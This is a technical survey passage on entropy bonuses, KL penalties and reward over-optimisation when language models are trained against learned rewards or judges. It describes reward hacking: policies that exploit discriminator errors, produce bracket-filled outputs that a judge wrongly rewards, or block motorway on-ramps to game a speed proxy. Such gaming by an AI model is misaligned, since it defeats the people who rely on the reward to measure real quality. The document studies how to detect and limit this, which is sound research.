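In AIRL, an entropy bonus appears without anyone adding it, because Fu and colleagues built the policy's own probability into the discriminator, $D = e^f/(e^f + \pi)$. Writing out the logit reward shows the bonus:

$$\log\frac{D}{1-D} = \log\frac{e^f}{e^f+\pi} - \log\frac{\pi}{e^f+\pi} = f - \log\pi$$

The average of $-\log\pi$ over the policy's own actions is the policy's entropy, so maximising AIRL's reward, $f - \log\pi$, is the same as maximising $f$ plus an entropy bonus with $\alpha = 1$.

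This bonus lets AIRL match an expert whose choices vary. Suppose an expert goes left 60% of the time and right 40%. At the optimum, $f$ is the logarithm of the expert's probability, so a policy that maximised $f$ alone would always go left. With the bonus, the best policy is proportional to $e^f$, which is the expert's 60–40 split. A policy that currently goes left 90% of the time would receive a reward of $\log(0.6/0.9) = -0.41$ for left and $\log(0.4/0.1) = 1.39$ for right, so training would make it go right more often.

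Using a perfect adversarial discriminator's logit as the reward has an effect similar to an entropy bonus, because the logit is $\log p_{\text{ref}} - \log p_{\text{policy}}$. A success classifier or preference model that engineers train once and then freeze has no $-\log p_{\text{policy}}$ term, so they have to add an entropy bonus if they want one.

An entropy term in the *discriminator's* loss usually rewards the discriminator for uncertain outputs, using $-D\log D - (1-D)\log(1-D)$, which is largest at $D = 0.5$. This makes the scores less extreme and so changes the reward, but unlike an entropy bonus for the policy, it does not directly reward the policy for varying its behaviour. Chirra and colleagues included this kind of entropy bonus in their comparison of discriminator regularisers.

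### A guarantee against some reward errors

Several papers prove that entropy regularisation protects a policy against errors in its reward. Eysenbach and Levine (2019), in *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?*, start from the fact that for any distribution $q$,

$$-\sum_y \pi(y)\log q(y) = H(\pi) + \text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,q)$$

The right-hand side is smallest when $q = \pi$, where it equals the entropy. With $\alpha = 1$, the regularised objective is therefore

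$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r] + H(\pi) = \min_q\, \mathbb{E}_\pi[\,r - \log q\,]$$

A policy that maximises reward plus entropy also maximises its average reward against an imaginary adversary. The adversary replaces the reward $r$ with $r - \log q$, where $q$ is the probability distribution that makes the policy's average reward as low as possible.

In *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust*, Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka (2021) extended the result to many other regularisers. They proved that the policy that maximises the regularised objective is also optimal, without regularisation, for the adversary's worst-case reward.

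Eysenbach and Levine's adversary has an odd limitation. Because $-\log q$ is never negative for discrete actions, it can only *raise* rewards. Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, pointed this out and replaced the entropy with a penalty for the KL divergence from a uniform distribution $u$. That divergence is $\log n - H(\pi)$, so the best policy is the same, but the adversary can now lower some rewards. Its limit is

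$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_y \exp\!\left(\frac{r(y) - r'(y)}{\alpha}\right) \le 1$$

where $r'$ is the changed reward. For every $r'$ within this limit, the policy's average reward is at least $\mathbb{E}_\pi[r] - \alpha\,\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,u)$.

In the example with three answers and $\alpha = 0.1$, the adversary's best move is to lower the exploit's reward by 0.08, raise the good answer's by 0.02 and raise the poor answer's by 0.82, which gives all three a reward of about 0.92. Brekelmans and colleagues show that the adversary typically makes all of the best policy's actions equally good. Every policy is optimal when all answers earn the same reward, so being optimal for the worst-case reward is a weak property. The result's lower bound on reward is more useful.

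Eysenbach and Levine tested the theory on ten small problems, each with five actions and noisy rewards. The entropy-regularised policy reached the best possible worst-case reward. Fictitious play, an older method for solving games, failed unless it was given the rewards of all five actions at every step. The experiment confirms the mathematics, but it used reward changes from the set covered by the theorem, so it provides little evidence about a real discriminator's errors.

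### Do real discriminator errors satisfy the limit?

To apply the theorem, let $r$ be the learned reward and $r'$ the true one, so that $r - r'$ is the amount by which the discriminator overrates an answer. If it overrates some answers and underrates none, every term in the sum is at least 1 and some are larger. The average then exceeds 1 for any value of $\alpha$, so this kind of error is always outside the set.

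Underrating other answers can bring the average back down, but the underrating may have to be extreme. If the exploit in the three-answer example is worth 0 instead of 1, its term at $\alpha = 0.1$ is $e^{10}/3$, or about 7,300, which no amount of underrating can offset. Husain and colleagues express the same limit as a penalty on the adversary. At $\alpha = 0.1$, lowering that one reward by 1 would incur a penalty of about 734 but reduce the policy's expected reward by at most 1.

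An error outside the set can still be nearly harmless. Adding a constant $c$ to the true reward of every answer doesn't change which policies are better, and a large enough $c$ brings any error into the set. The smallest such constant is

$$c = \alpha\log\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_y e^{(r(y)-r'(y))/\alpha}\right)$$

The guaranteed true reward is then the original guarantee minus $c$. How much this costs depends on how many answers the discriminator overrates. Suppose there are a million possible answers, of which 1,000 are good and correctly score 0.9. The exploits score 1 but are worth 0, and all other answers correctly score 0. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the best regularised policies are:

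| Number of exploits | Policy's exploit rate | Policy's good-answer rate | Guaranteed true reward | Actual true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | 89% | 0.22 | 0.80 |
| 100 | 19% | 72% | 0.13 | 0.65 |
| 10,000 | 96% | 4% | 0.004 | 0.03 |

Without the entropy bonus, a single exploit would be enough to reduce the true reward to zero. The bonus protects well against an isolated overrated answer, because the policy would have to give up a lot of entropy to concentrate on it. It protects poorly against a large family of overrated answers, such as those containing a phrase that makes a judge accept any wrong solution, because the policy can keep the phrase and vary the solution freely.

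### Exploration, hedging and collapse

Researchers use entropy bonuses for several purposes, and a learned reward affects each differently. The usual one is exploration, because a policy that varies its behaviour has more chances to find something better. Nachum and colleagues call this exploration *undirected* because the bonus encourages every unlikely action regardless of its reward. They argue that it works poorly when only a long, exact sequence of actions earns a reward.

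Their alternative gives extra weight to sampled sequences whose reward is high compared with the probability the policy gives them. On simple algorithmic tasks, it clearly outperformed the entropy bonus. In two of five runs on multi-digit addition, it learned a policy that could add 2,000-digit numbers after training on sequences of at most 33 digits. The reward there was based on an accurate check of each output. With a learned reward, the same method would also give extra weight to rare answers that the discriminator scores too highly.

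Eysenbach and Levine doubt that exploration fully explains the success of entropy bonuses. Ordinary reinforcement learning can also train random policies, and many papers that use the bonus switch off the randomness when they evaluate the policy.

Another suggested explanation is a form of hedging. Suppose a policy can keep trying until it succeeds, but doesn't know which of several outcomes counts as success. If outcome $y$ is the right one with probability $p(y)$, and the policy tries it with probability $\pi(y)$, the expected number of attempts is $\sum_y p(y)/\pi(y)$. This is lowest when $\pi(y)$ is proportional to $\sqrt{p(y)}$. With two outcomes that have probabilities of 80% and 20%, the best policy tries the first two-thirds of the time and needs 1.8 attempts on average. A policy that always tries the likelier outcome has a 20% chance of never succeeding. An entropy bonus with $\alpha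 = 1$ and a reward of $\frac{1}{2}\log p(y)$ gives the same policy as hedging.

This kind of hedging is useful when someone can recognise a success among several attempts, such as a user who asks for five drafts and picks one. If each user sees only one answer, a policy that varies between a good answer and an exploit still gives many users the exploit.

Designers also use entropy to prevent *collapse*, in which a policy gives nearly the same output every time. If many answers earn the same reward, a policy that repeats one of them scores as well as a policy that uses them all, unless an entropy bonus raises the score of the more varied policy. Preventing collapse matters more for generating stories or images than for controlling a robot that has to insert a peg.

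The name "entropy regularisation" can be confusing because *Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models via Stochastic Control* (Tang, 2024) uses it for a KL penalty for moving away from the pretrained model. The penalty keeps image generators from overfitting a learned reward. The best policy then gives each output a probability proportional to its probability under the pretrained model times $e^{r/\alpha}$, where $r$ is the reward and $\alpha$ is the weight of the penalty, so outputs that were rare before training tend to stay rare.

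### How entropy changes during GRPO

A language model's entropy usually falls during fine-tuning. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *On the Entropy Dynamics in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, calculated how a single update changes the entropy $H$ of the model's choice of next token. If an update raises the logit of a token with probability $p$ by a small amount $\varepsilon$, the change is approximately

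$$\Delta H \approx -\varepsilon\, p\,(H + \log p)$$

Rewarding a token therefore lowers entropy if $p$ is above $e^{-H}$ and raises it if $p$ is below. Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The entropy $H$ is then 0.80 and $e^{-H}$ is 0.45, so rewarding the first token lowers entropy and rewarding either of the others raises it. Penalising a token has the opposite effect.

A GRPO step changes the logits of all tokens at once. Writing $S_i = p_i(H + \log p_i)$ for each token, the change in entropy after sampling token $k$ with advantage $A$ is approximately

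$$\Delta H \approx -\eta A\,\Big(S_k - \sum_i p_i S_i\Big)$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. Averaged over the tokens the policy samples, the expression in brackets is zero. If advantages were unrelated to how likely the tokens were, entropy would therefore stay about the same on average. It falls when the model's more likely tokens also tend to have higher advantages, as often happens when a model already prefers safe answers that earn reward.

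This calculation applies whether or not the reward is correct. If a discriminator scores a rare kind of answer too highly, rewarding such answers raises entropy at first, because their distinctive tokens are unlikely. Entropy falls only once those tokens become common. A rise in entropy can therefore mean that the policy is learning new solutions or that it is starting to learn an exploit.

Wang and colleagues used the formula to slow the decline. Their method skips the updates for tokens whose predicted effect on entropy is unusually large, and they applied it only to tokens in answers with negative advantages. They trained two Qwen2.5 models on mathematics problems and sampled each test problem repeatedly:

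| Model and test | GRPO | GRPO with skipped updates |
|---|---|---|
| 7B, AIME 2024 | 16.9% | 19.7% |
| 7B, AIME 2025 | 15.4% | 16.4% |
| 14B, AIME 2024 | 22.5% | 23.3% |
| 14B, AIME 2025 | 17.6% | 20.6% |

The share of problems that the models solved at least once also rose. Ordinary GRPO left the 7B model with more problems that it either always or never solved than the modified version did. The training reward in these experiments depended on correct answers, so a new kind of answer could not earn reward just by fooling a discriminator.

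### Bonuses for accepted answers only

An ordinary entropy bonus also pays for variety among wrong answers, which usually far outnumber correct ones. Fu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Diversity*, calculated the consequence for a perfect yes-or-no reward. With $C$ correct answers and $W$ wrong ones, the best regularised policy is wrong with probability

$$\frac{W}{W + C\,e^{1/\alpha}}$$

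Suppose a correct answer earns a reward of 1, a wrong answer earns 0, and there are a million wrong answers for each correct one. The policy that maximises reward plus an entropy bonus then gives wrong answers 98% of its probability at $\alpha = 0.1$, but only 0.2% at $\alpha = 0.05$. Real training stops long before it reaches this optimum. In one set of experiments, an ordinary entropy bonus barely raised average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks, from 48.4% to 48.7% for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and from 58.9% to 59.2% for a 7-billion-parameter model.

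Their method, VEPO (validity-aware entropy policy optimization), pays the bonus only for answers that the reward accepts:

$$H_{\text{eff}} = -\sum_y r(y)\,\pi(y)\log\pi(y)$$

where $r(y)$ is 1 for an accepted answer and 0 otherwise. If the reward is perfect and $\alpha$ is between 0 and 1, the best policy spreads its probability evenly over the correct answers and never gives a wrong one. VEPO raised average accuracy to 50.6% for the smaller model and 61.1% for the larger one.

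VEPO also made the larger model's solutions more varied than GRPO did. Fu, Lin and colleagues took 441 problems that both methods could solve, sampled eight correct solutions per problem from each, and grouped the solutions by strategy. The average number of strategies per problem was 2.31 with GRPO and 2.68 with VEPO.

An entropy coefficient of 0.0001 was chosen from a range of 0.00003 to 0.01, because larger values kept the policy exploring for too long. The reward in these comparisons was an answer check, so the best coefficient could be different with a learned reward.

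The advantage of VEPO's bonus depends on the reward accepting the right answers. If errors occur at random with fixed rates, the average bonus becomes

$$\text{TPR}\cdot H_{\text{correct}} + \text{FPR}\cdot H_{\text{wrong}}$$

where $H_{\text{correct}}$ and $H_{\text{wrong}}$ are the parts of the policy's entropy that come from correct and wrong answers. False negatives shrink the payment for variety among correct answers, while false positives pay for variety among wrong ones. Even a low false-positive rate can matter, because wrong answers are so varied. Suppose a policy divides 10% of its probability evenly among 10 correct answers and 90% among 90,000 wrong ones. With a TPR of 0.80 and an FPR of 0.05, correct answers contribute 0.37 to the average bonus and wrong answers contribute 0.52.

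Fu, Lin and colleagues tested this by adding random errors to the answer check. The table gives the smaller model's average accuracy over three training runs:

| Added errors | GRPO | VEPO |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48.4% | 50.6% |
| 5% false negatives | 48.2% | 50.3% |
| 10% false negatives | 47.8% | 49.9% |
| 5% false positives | 47.6% | 49.6% |
| 10% false positives | 46.8% | 48.8% |

False positives hurt VEPO more than false negatives did, but they hurt plain GRPO almost as much. VEPO's lead over GRPO shrank only from 2.2 points to 2.0, so the misdirected part of the bonus did little harm at these error rates.

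A learned discriminator is probably a harder test, because its errors are not random. If a frozen discriminator with a fixed cut-off always accepts the same 100 correct and 900 wrong answers to a question, the best policy under VEPO's objective spreads its probability evenly over all 1,000 and is right only 10% of the time. The bonus also pushes the policy hardest towards accepted answers that it rarely gives. This helps when the answer is an unusual correct solution, but it also speeds up the spread of an exploit that the policy has only just started producing.

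## How much does a penalty for leaving the starting policy protect?

An entropy bonus encourages every unlikely answer, including exploits. A *KL penalty* instead charges the policy for favouring answers that the starting model, $\pi_0$, rarely gave. The training objective becomes

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[r] - \beta\,\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, most RLHF implementations as of 2026 use it. With PPO, the training code typically subtracts $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_0)$ at each token and adds the learned reward at the last one. The logarithms sum to the log-ratio for the whole answer, and the average of that sum over the policy's answers is the KL divergence.

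*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) splits the penalty into two parts:

$$-\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) = H(\pi) + \sum_y \pi(y)\log\pi_0(y)$$

If $\pi_0$ is uniform, the last term is a constant and the penalty is an ordinary entropy bonus. Otherwise, that term favours answers the starting model was likely to give. A KL penalty is therefore entropy regularisation measured from the starting model instead of from uniform randomness. The best policy changes accordingly, from $e^{r/\beta}/Z$ to

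$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}$$

Dividing the probabilities of two answers removes $Z$, as *GARDO* (2025), a paper on image generators, does:

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \frac{\pi_0(y_1)}{\pi_0(y_2)}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(y_1)-r(y_2)}{\beta}\right)$$

Suppose the starting model gives one exploit for every 1,000 honest answers, and the discriminator scores the exploit 0.5 higher.

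| $\beta$ | Odds multiplied by | Final odds, exploit to honest answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 22,026 | 22 to 1 |
| 0.1 | 148 | 0.15 to 1 |
| 0.5 | 2.7 | 0.003 to 1 |

With a plain entropy bonus, the exploit would be more likely than the honest answer at every coefficient. With a penalty for leaving the starting policy, the exploit's initial rarity counts against it, but the result is very sensitive to $\beta$. The exploit and the honest answer are equally likely when $\beta$ is about 0.07, and a designer who doesn't know the exploit can't calculate that value. As with the entropy bonus, a large family of exploits is harder to contain because the result depends on the family's combined starting odds.

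### Heavy-tailed errors

In the example, the exploit's lead was only 0.5. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) considers learned rewards that can be wrong by any amount. The learned reward is $U = V + X$, where $V$ is the true reward and $X$ is the error. The results depend on how quickly extreme values become rare among the starting model's answers. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the chance of exceeding $t$ falls more slowly than any exponential, as $1/t^2$ does. Otherwise it is light-tailed, like the normal distribution.

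Suppose errors make the learned reward heavy-tailed with a finite average, the true reward is light-tailed, and the reward depends only on the finished text. Then a policy can have an average learned reward above any target and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the starting model. As that divergence shrinks to zero, the policy's average true reward approaches a value no higher than the starting model's.

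The proof constructs such a policy by choosing a high reward $t$ and making answers that score above $t$ more common, until their share is roughly $c/t$. Each of them scores at least $t$, so the average reward rises by about $c$ or more. The table shows how much KL divergence a gain of 20 requires under two invented reward distributions.

| Chance of a reward above $t$ | $t$ | New share of answers above $t$ | Gain in average reward | KL divergence |
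|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1/t^2$ (heavy) | 1,000 | 1% | 20 | 0.08 |
| $1/t^2$ (heavy) | 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 20 | 0.00015 |
| $e^{-t}$ (light) | 1,000 | 2% | 20 | 19.9 |
| $e^{-t}$ (light) | 1,000,000 | 0.002% | 20 | 20.0 |

With the heavy tail, the policy can make the same gain with almost no penalty by moving to rarer and more extreme answers. In the second row, only one answer in 100,000 has changed, so the policy is hardly better or worse than before, yet its average learned reward has risen by 20. With the light tail, extreme answers are so rare under the starting policy that the penalty stays large.

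Kwa and colleagues also proved that weakening the penalty towards zero can raise the best policy's true reward without limit. This holds when the error and the true reward are independent and light-tailed, the true reward has no upper limit, and the learned reward varies continuously.

The doubtful premise is that the discriminator's errors are independent of the true reward. Suppose the true reward follows a standard normal distribution, and the discriminator is exact except on answers with a true reward between −1 and 1, where its errors have a standard deviation of 2. The errors average zero and have light tails, but nearly all of the extreme scores belong to these middling answers, so selecting for ever higher scores never pushes the average true reward past 1. Kwa and colleagues think that real reward models violate independence, and that this may explain why policies over-optimise them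 even when their scores look light-tailed.

The heavy-tailed result also shows only that bad policies exist, not that training finds them. With a fixed $\beta$, Kwa and colleagues expect the reward and the divergence to grow together, which may leave room for real improvement. They are more pessimistic about training that holds the divergence at a fixed target, because a policy can then keep raising its average score by making rare exploits more extreme while its other answers get worse.

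"Catastrophic Goodhart" (2024) measured the tails of the score distributions of two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. Both are small and old by current standards. On 30,000 random token sequences, the Pythia model's scores looked roughly normal, while Starling's were ambiguous. Starling's scores looked light-tailed on 16,000 texts written by a chatbot. An adversarial search for high-scoring text also found nothing extreme. A policy that used the highest-scoring text from that search 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 from the starting policy and gain less than 0.03 in average reward. However, the search covered a tiny part of the possible texts, and light-tailed scores suggest but don't prove that a reward model's errors are light-tailed.

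*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) replaces the KL divergence with the Rényi divergence, which more heavily penalizes making very rare answers common. It proves that, for a family of distributions that includes some with heavy tails, limiting this divergence also limits how far the learned reward can rise.

### What a bounded reward changes

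A reward between 0 and 1, such as a discriminator's probability, cannot produce the unlimited gains in the heavy-tailed theorem. The formula for the best policy also limits how much any answer's probability can grow. Since no reward is negative, $Z$ is at least 1, and since no reward exceeds 1, the probability can grow by at most a factor of $e^{1/\beta}$. That factor is about 7 at $\beta = 0.5$ and 22,000 at $\beta = 0.1$. An exploit that starts with a probability of one in a million can therefore reach at most 2.2% at $\beta = 0.1$. At $\beta = 0.05$ the factor is about 485 million, so the bound for the same exploit is above 100% and provides no protection.

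The bound has to apply to each answer's reward. Kwa and colleagues point out that capping only the average reward makes matters worse, because a policy can reach the cap with a few extreme answers and then has an incentive to stay close to the starting model otherwise. Bounding can also distort a task whose true reward is heavy-tailed. For example, a stock-trading agent with clipped rewards would have no incentive to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one.

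In their PAR experiments with PPO, Fu, Zhao and colleagues found that raising the penalty coefficient $\beta$ from 0.01 to 0.1 lowered the learned reward but raised the win rate against the starting model. Lowering a cap on the raw reward had a similar effect.

### Penalising the states a policy visits

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) treat a stand-in reward as reasonable if it has a positive correlation $\rho$ with the true reward over the states and actions of a starting policy. They call such a reward a *correlated proxy*. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the starting policy. In a traffic simulator, for instance, average speed is a good proxy for short commutes when people drive normally. But a policy trained to maximise average speed used the cars it controlled to block motorway on-ramps, which kept motorway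 traffic fast and left the cars on the ramps waiting indefinitely.

Let $G_{\text{proxy}}$ and $G_{\text{true}}$ be the policy's gains over the starting policy, each measured in standard deviations of that reward under the starting policy. Laidlaw and colleagues proved that

$$G_{\text{true}} \ge \frac{1}{\rho}\left(G_{\text{proxy}} - \sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2}\right), \qquad \chi^2 = \mathbb{E}_\mu\!\left[\frac{\mu}{\mu_0} - 1\right]$$

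Here $\mu$ is the policy's *occupancy measure*, the distribution of states and actions it visits, and $\mu_0$ is the starting policy's. If the correlation is 0.8 and the proxy gain and $\chi^2$ (chi-squared) divergence are both 1, the true gain is at least 0.5. If reaching the same proxy gain takes a divergence of 4, the bound falls to −0.25 and no longer rules out reward hacking.

The $\chi^2$ divergence averages the ratio $\mu/\mu_0$, while the KL divergence averages its logarithm. If a behaviour's frequency rises from one in a million under the starting policy to 1%, it adds about 0.09 to the KL divergence and 100 to the $\chi^2$ divergence. If it started at one in a billion, it adds about 0.16 and 100,000. A $\chi^2$ penalty therefore penalises making extremely rare behaviour frequent much more heavily than a KL penalty does.

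The usual KL penalty also compares only the actions that two policies choose in a given state. Small differences in action can add up over time. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, one policy gave only slightly less insulin than the starting policy, but the patient's glucose drifted far outside the healthy range. A penalty that compares the states the policies visit captures this drift. To estimate this penalty, Laidlaw and colleagues trained a discriminator to tell the two policies' states and actions apart, then reduced the proxy reward by an amount based on the discriminator's logit.

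The table compares the penalties in five environments. It gives the median true reward over five runs, using the best coefficient for each penalty. The columns for visited states show the better of two versions of the penalty, one with actions and one without.

| Environment | Starting policy | No penalty | KL, actions | KL, visited states | $\chi^2$, visited states | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
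| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.25 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −10.24 | −10.68 | −2.65 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −48.9 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomato watering | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 7.07 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | same as actions | 16.94 | not tested |

Every penalty prevented the disasters in the "no penalty" column. But in the pandemic and glucose tasks, the ordinary KL penalty on actions gave almost no improvement over the starting policy, while penalties on visited states did improve on it. In those two tasks, the choice between penalising actions and penalising visited states mattered much more than the choice of divergence. For a chatbot that gives one answer per prompt, penalising actions and penalising visited states are equivalent, and the advantage of $\chi^2$ there was smaller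 than the variation between runs with KL. Laidlaw and colleagues expect the distinction between actions and states to matter for language models that hold long conversations or use tools.

Only the chatbot's proxy was a learned reward; the others were hand-written formulas. Choosing the best coefficient also required the true reward, so a designer without it would probably get worse results than those in the table.

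### Experiments on the coefficient

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, tuned the KL penalty separately for several kinds of reward and compared it with their own method, gradient regularisation, which penalises large policy gradients. They suspect that exploits tend to be narrow peaks in the reward, so their method steers training towards policies whose learned reward changes little when their parameters change slightly. The first row shows win rates against reference answers, and the others show accuracy on school mathematics problems.

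| Reward | Policy size | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference reward model | 3B | 26.3% | 44.2% | 52.8% | 59.2% |
| Judge | 0.5B | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| Judge | 1.5B | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |
| Answer check | 0.5B | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| Answer check | 1.5B | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |

The KL penalty helped with both learned rewards, and it helped most when the smaller, 1.5B policy was trained with a judge. Without the penalty, that policy lost nearly all of its ability and produced answers full of brackets and invented tags, which the judge wrongly rewarded even though it was given the correct answer. When the reward was an answer check, which is much harder to exploit, the penalty lowered the smaller policy's accuracy by eight points.

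*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) found a similar pattern without changing the type of reward. A KL penalty helped a lot with an ordinary reward model, but hurt with one fine-tuned to avoid overrating unfamiliar answers.

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* provides the clearest evidence against relying on the penalty. The study trained Llama-3.1-8B with penalty coefficients of 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1 against a 14-billion-parameter judge that scored answers without reasoning first. All five policies exploited the judge in much the same way.

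The scale of the reward may explain part of the disagreement. That experiment used GRPO, which divides by the group's standard deviation. When scores are close together, this weakens a KL penalty, as it does an entropy bonus. A coefficient above 0.1 might have worked, though perhaps by preventing most learning. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), the coefficients for four small models ranged from 0.005 to 0.1, so a value that suits one model is a poor guide for another.

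Moving the reference point can help more than changing $\beta$. Ackermann and colleagues tested *reference resets*, which periodically replace $\pi_0$ in the penalty with the current policy. On a summarisation task, resets raised the win rate of a 1-billion-parameter model from 62.2% to 78.1%. In theory, training to the optimum in $k$ rounds, with a reset between rounds, gives the same policy as a single round with the coefficient $\beta/k$. But no fixed coefficient matched the resets, so the formula for the optimum doesn't capture some effect of the training process.

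### What a strong penalty costs

The penalty treats a rare good answer exactly like a rare exploit. If an unusual correct solution starts at odds of 1 to 1,000 against a common mistake and scores 0.5 higher, it also ends at 0.003 to 1 with $\beta = 0.5$. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) concludes that a KL penalty preserves useful variety when the starting model is capable, but can hold back a weak one. In mathematics training, *PrAg-PO* (2026) reports that a coefficient of 0.04 delayed the collapse of GRPO training but substantially lowered accuracy.

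A threshold removes the exploit's reward advantage but creates a different problem. If an exploit and a correct answer both earn 1, the exponential factor is 1 and the odds between them stay at the starting model's value for every $\beta$. In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) tested whether keeping these odds is desirable, using a tiny model that multiplied single digits. For each of 64 problems, the checker accepted the right product and one specific wrong answer. Before training, about 13% of the model's rewarded answers were wrong.

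When each wrong answer passed on only one problem, training without a penalty cut that share to about 2.5%. Each wrong answer was rejected on the other 63 problems, and because all the problems shared the model's parameters, those rejections made it less likely everywhere. Raising the penalty coefficient $\beta$ to 0.3 kept the share at its starting level and lowered accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%. When the same wrong answer passed on all 64 problems, no rejections made it less likely, and with larger training steps it came to make up most of the rewarded answers. Staying near the starting model is better than that outcome, so the penalty's value depends on what training would do without it.

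Weakening the penalty can also favor a repetitive policy over a more varied one. Suppose one policy earns a yes-or-no reward 99% of the time by repeating a few safe answers, at a KL divergence of 8, while a more varied policy earns it 95% of the time at a divergence of 3. The repetitive policy scores higher whenever $\beta$ is below 0.008. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that this happens in general when a model can't represent the ideal policy exactly, because with a small $\beta$, any advantage in how often a policy earns the reward outweighs closeness to the starting model.

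A stronger penalty doesn't fully restore the lost variety either. In experiments in *ARMOR* (2026), raising $\beta$ sharply reduced $\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$, the divergence in the penalty, but $\text{KL}(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi)$ fell much more slowly. The second divergence is large when the policy has stopped giving answers that the starting model gave, so $\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$ can be low even after the policy has lost many of its ways of solving a problem.

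## How do policies exploit a learned reward?

A policy is hacking its reward when the learned reward keeps rising but the true reward doesn't keep up. The training curve looks the same whether the policy is improving or only fooling the discriminator, so researchers keep a true reward, or the best available stand-in, out of training. At regular intervals, they score a sample of the policy's outputs with both rewards. A widening gap between the two averages means the policy is exploiting errors in the learned reward.

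A policy that exploits a learned reward may still improve on the true reward, but by less than the learned reward suggests. If the true reward falls, training is making the policy worse, which researchers call *over-optimisation*.

The withheld reward can be an exact answer check, a larger reward model or a stronger judge. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to check the policy's answers to 1,000 training questions against the answer key at each checkpoint of a mathematics run. On a separate sample, GPT-4o's verdicts agreed closely with human annotators' verdicts.

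### Over-optimisation curves

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how the true reward changes as a policy moves away from its starting point. Human ratings would have cost too much, so they treated the scores of a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the truth. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, which they used to train "proxy" reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised against a proxy and recorded the gold score.

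They did this with PPO and with *best-of-n sampling*, which draws $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Writing $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, they found that the gain in gold score followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods, but in both, $\alpha$ drives the early improvement and $\beta$ the later decline. The peak is at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$ for best-of-n and at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ for reinforcement learning. The gain falls back to zero at $d = \alpha/\beta$ and $d = e^{\alpha/\beta}$, respectively. Best-of-n thus loses its entire gain at four times the KL divergence of its peak, and reinforcement learning at about 7.4 times. Gao and colleagues proposed the best-of-n formula after seeing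 results for $n$ up to 1,000, and it held when they tested it up to 60,000.

Larger proxies gave better gold scores. For reinforcement learning, $\alpha$ was nearly the same at every proxy size, so the difference came almost entirely from $\beta$. More training data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of any size barely beat chance. Policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same divergence and had almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. A KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

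Could simple noise in the proxy explain these curves? Suppose the proxy score is the true score plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed. Among answers whose proxy score is $s$ above average, the true score is above average by

$$s \cdot \frac{\text{Var(true)}}{\text{Var(true)} + \text{Var(noise)}}$$

If the variances are equal, half of the apparent gain is real. The true score rises less than the proxy score, but it still rises. The gold score in the experiments eventually fell, so the proxies' errors can't all have been noise of this kind.

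*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that over-optimisation also occurs in methods that train a policy directly on preference pairs, with no separate reward model. The reinforcement learning formula fitted the results of these methods with about half the error of a quadratic curve.

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of data, but Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) gave one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They assume that the true rewards of different answers are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. A standard inequality then limits the average gain of a policy with KL divergence $K$ to $K/t + t\sigma^2/2$ for every positive $t$. The limit is tightest at $t = \sqrt{2K}/\sigma$, where it equals $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. This explains why the gain first grows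 with the square root of the divergence.

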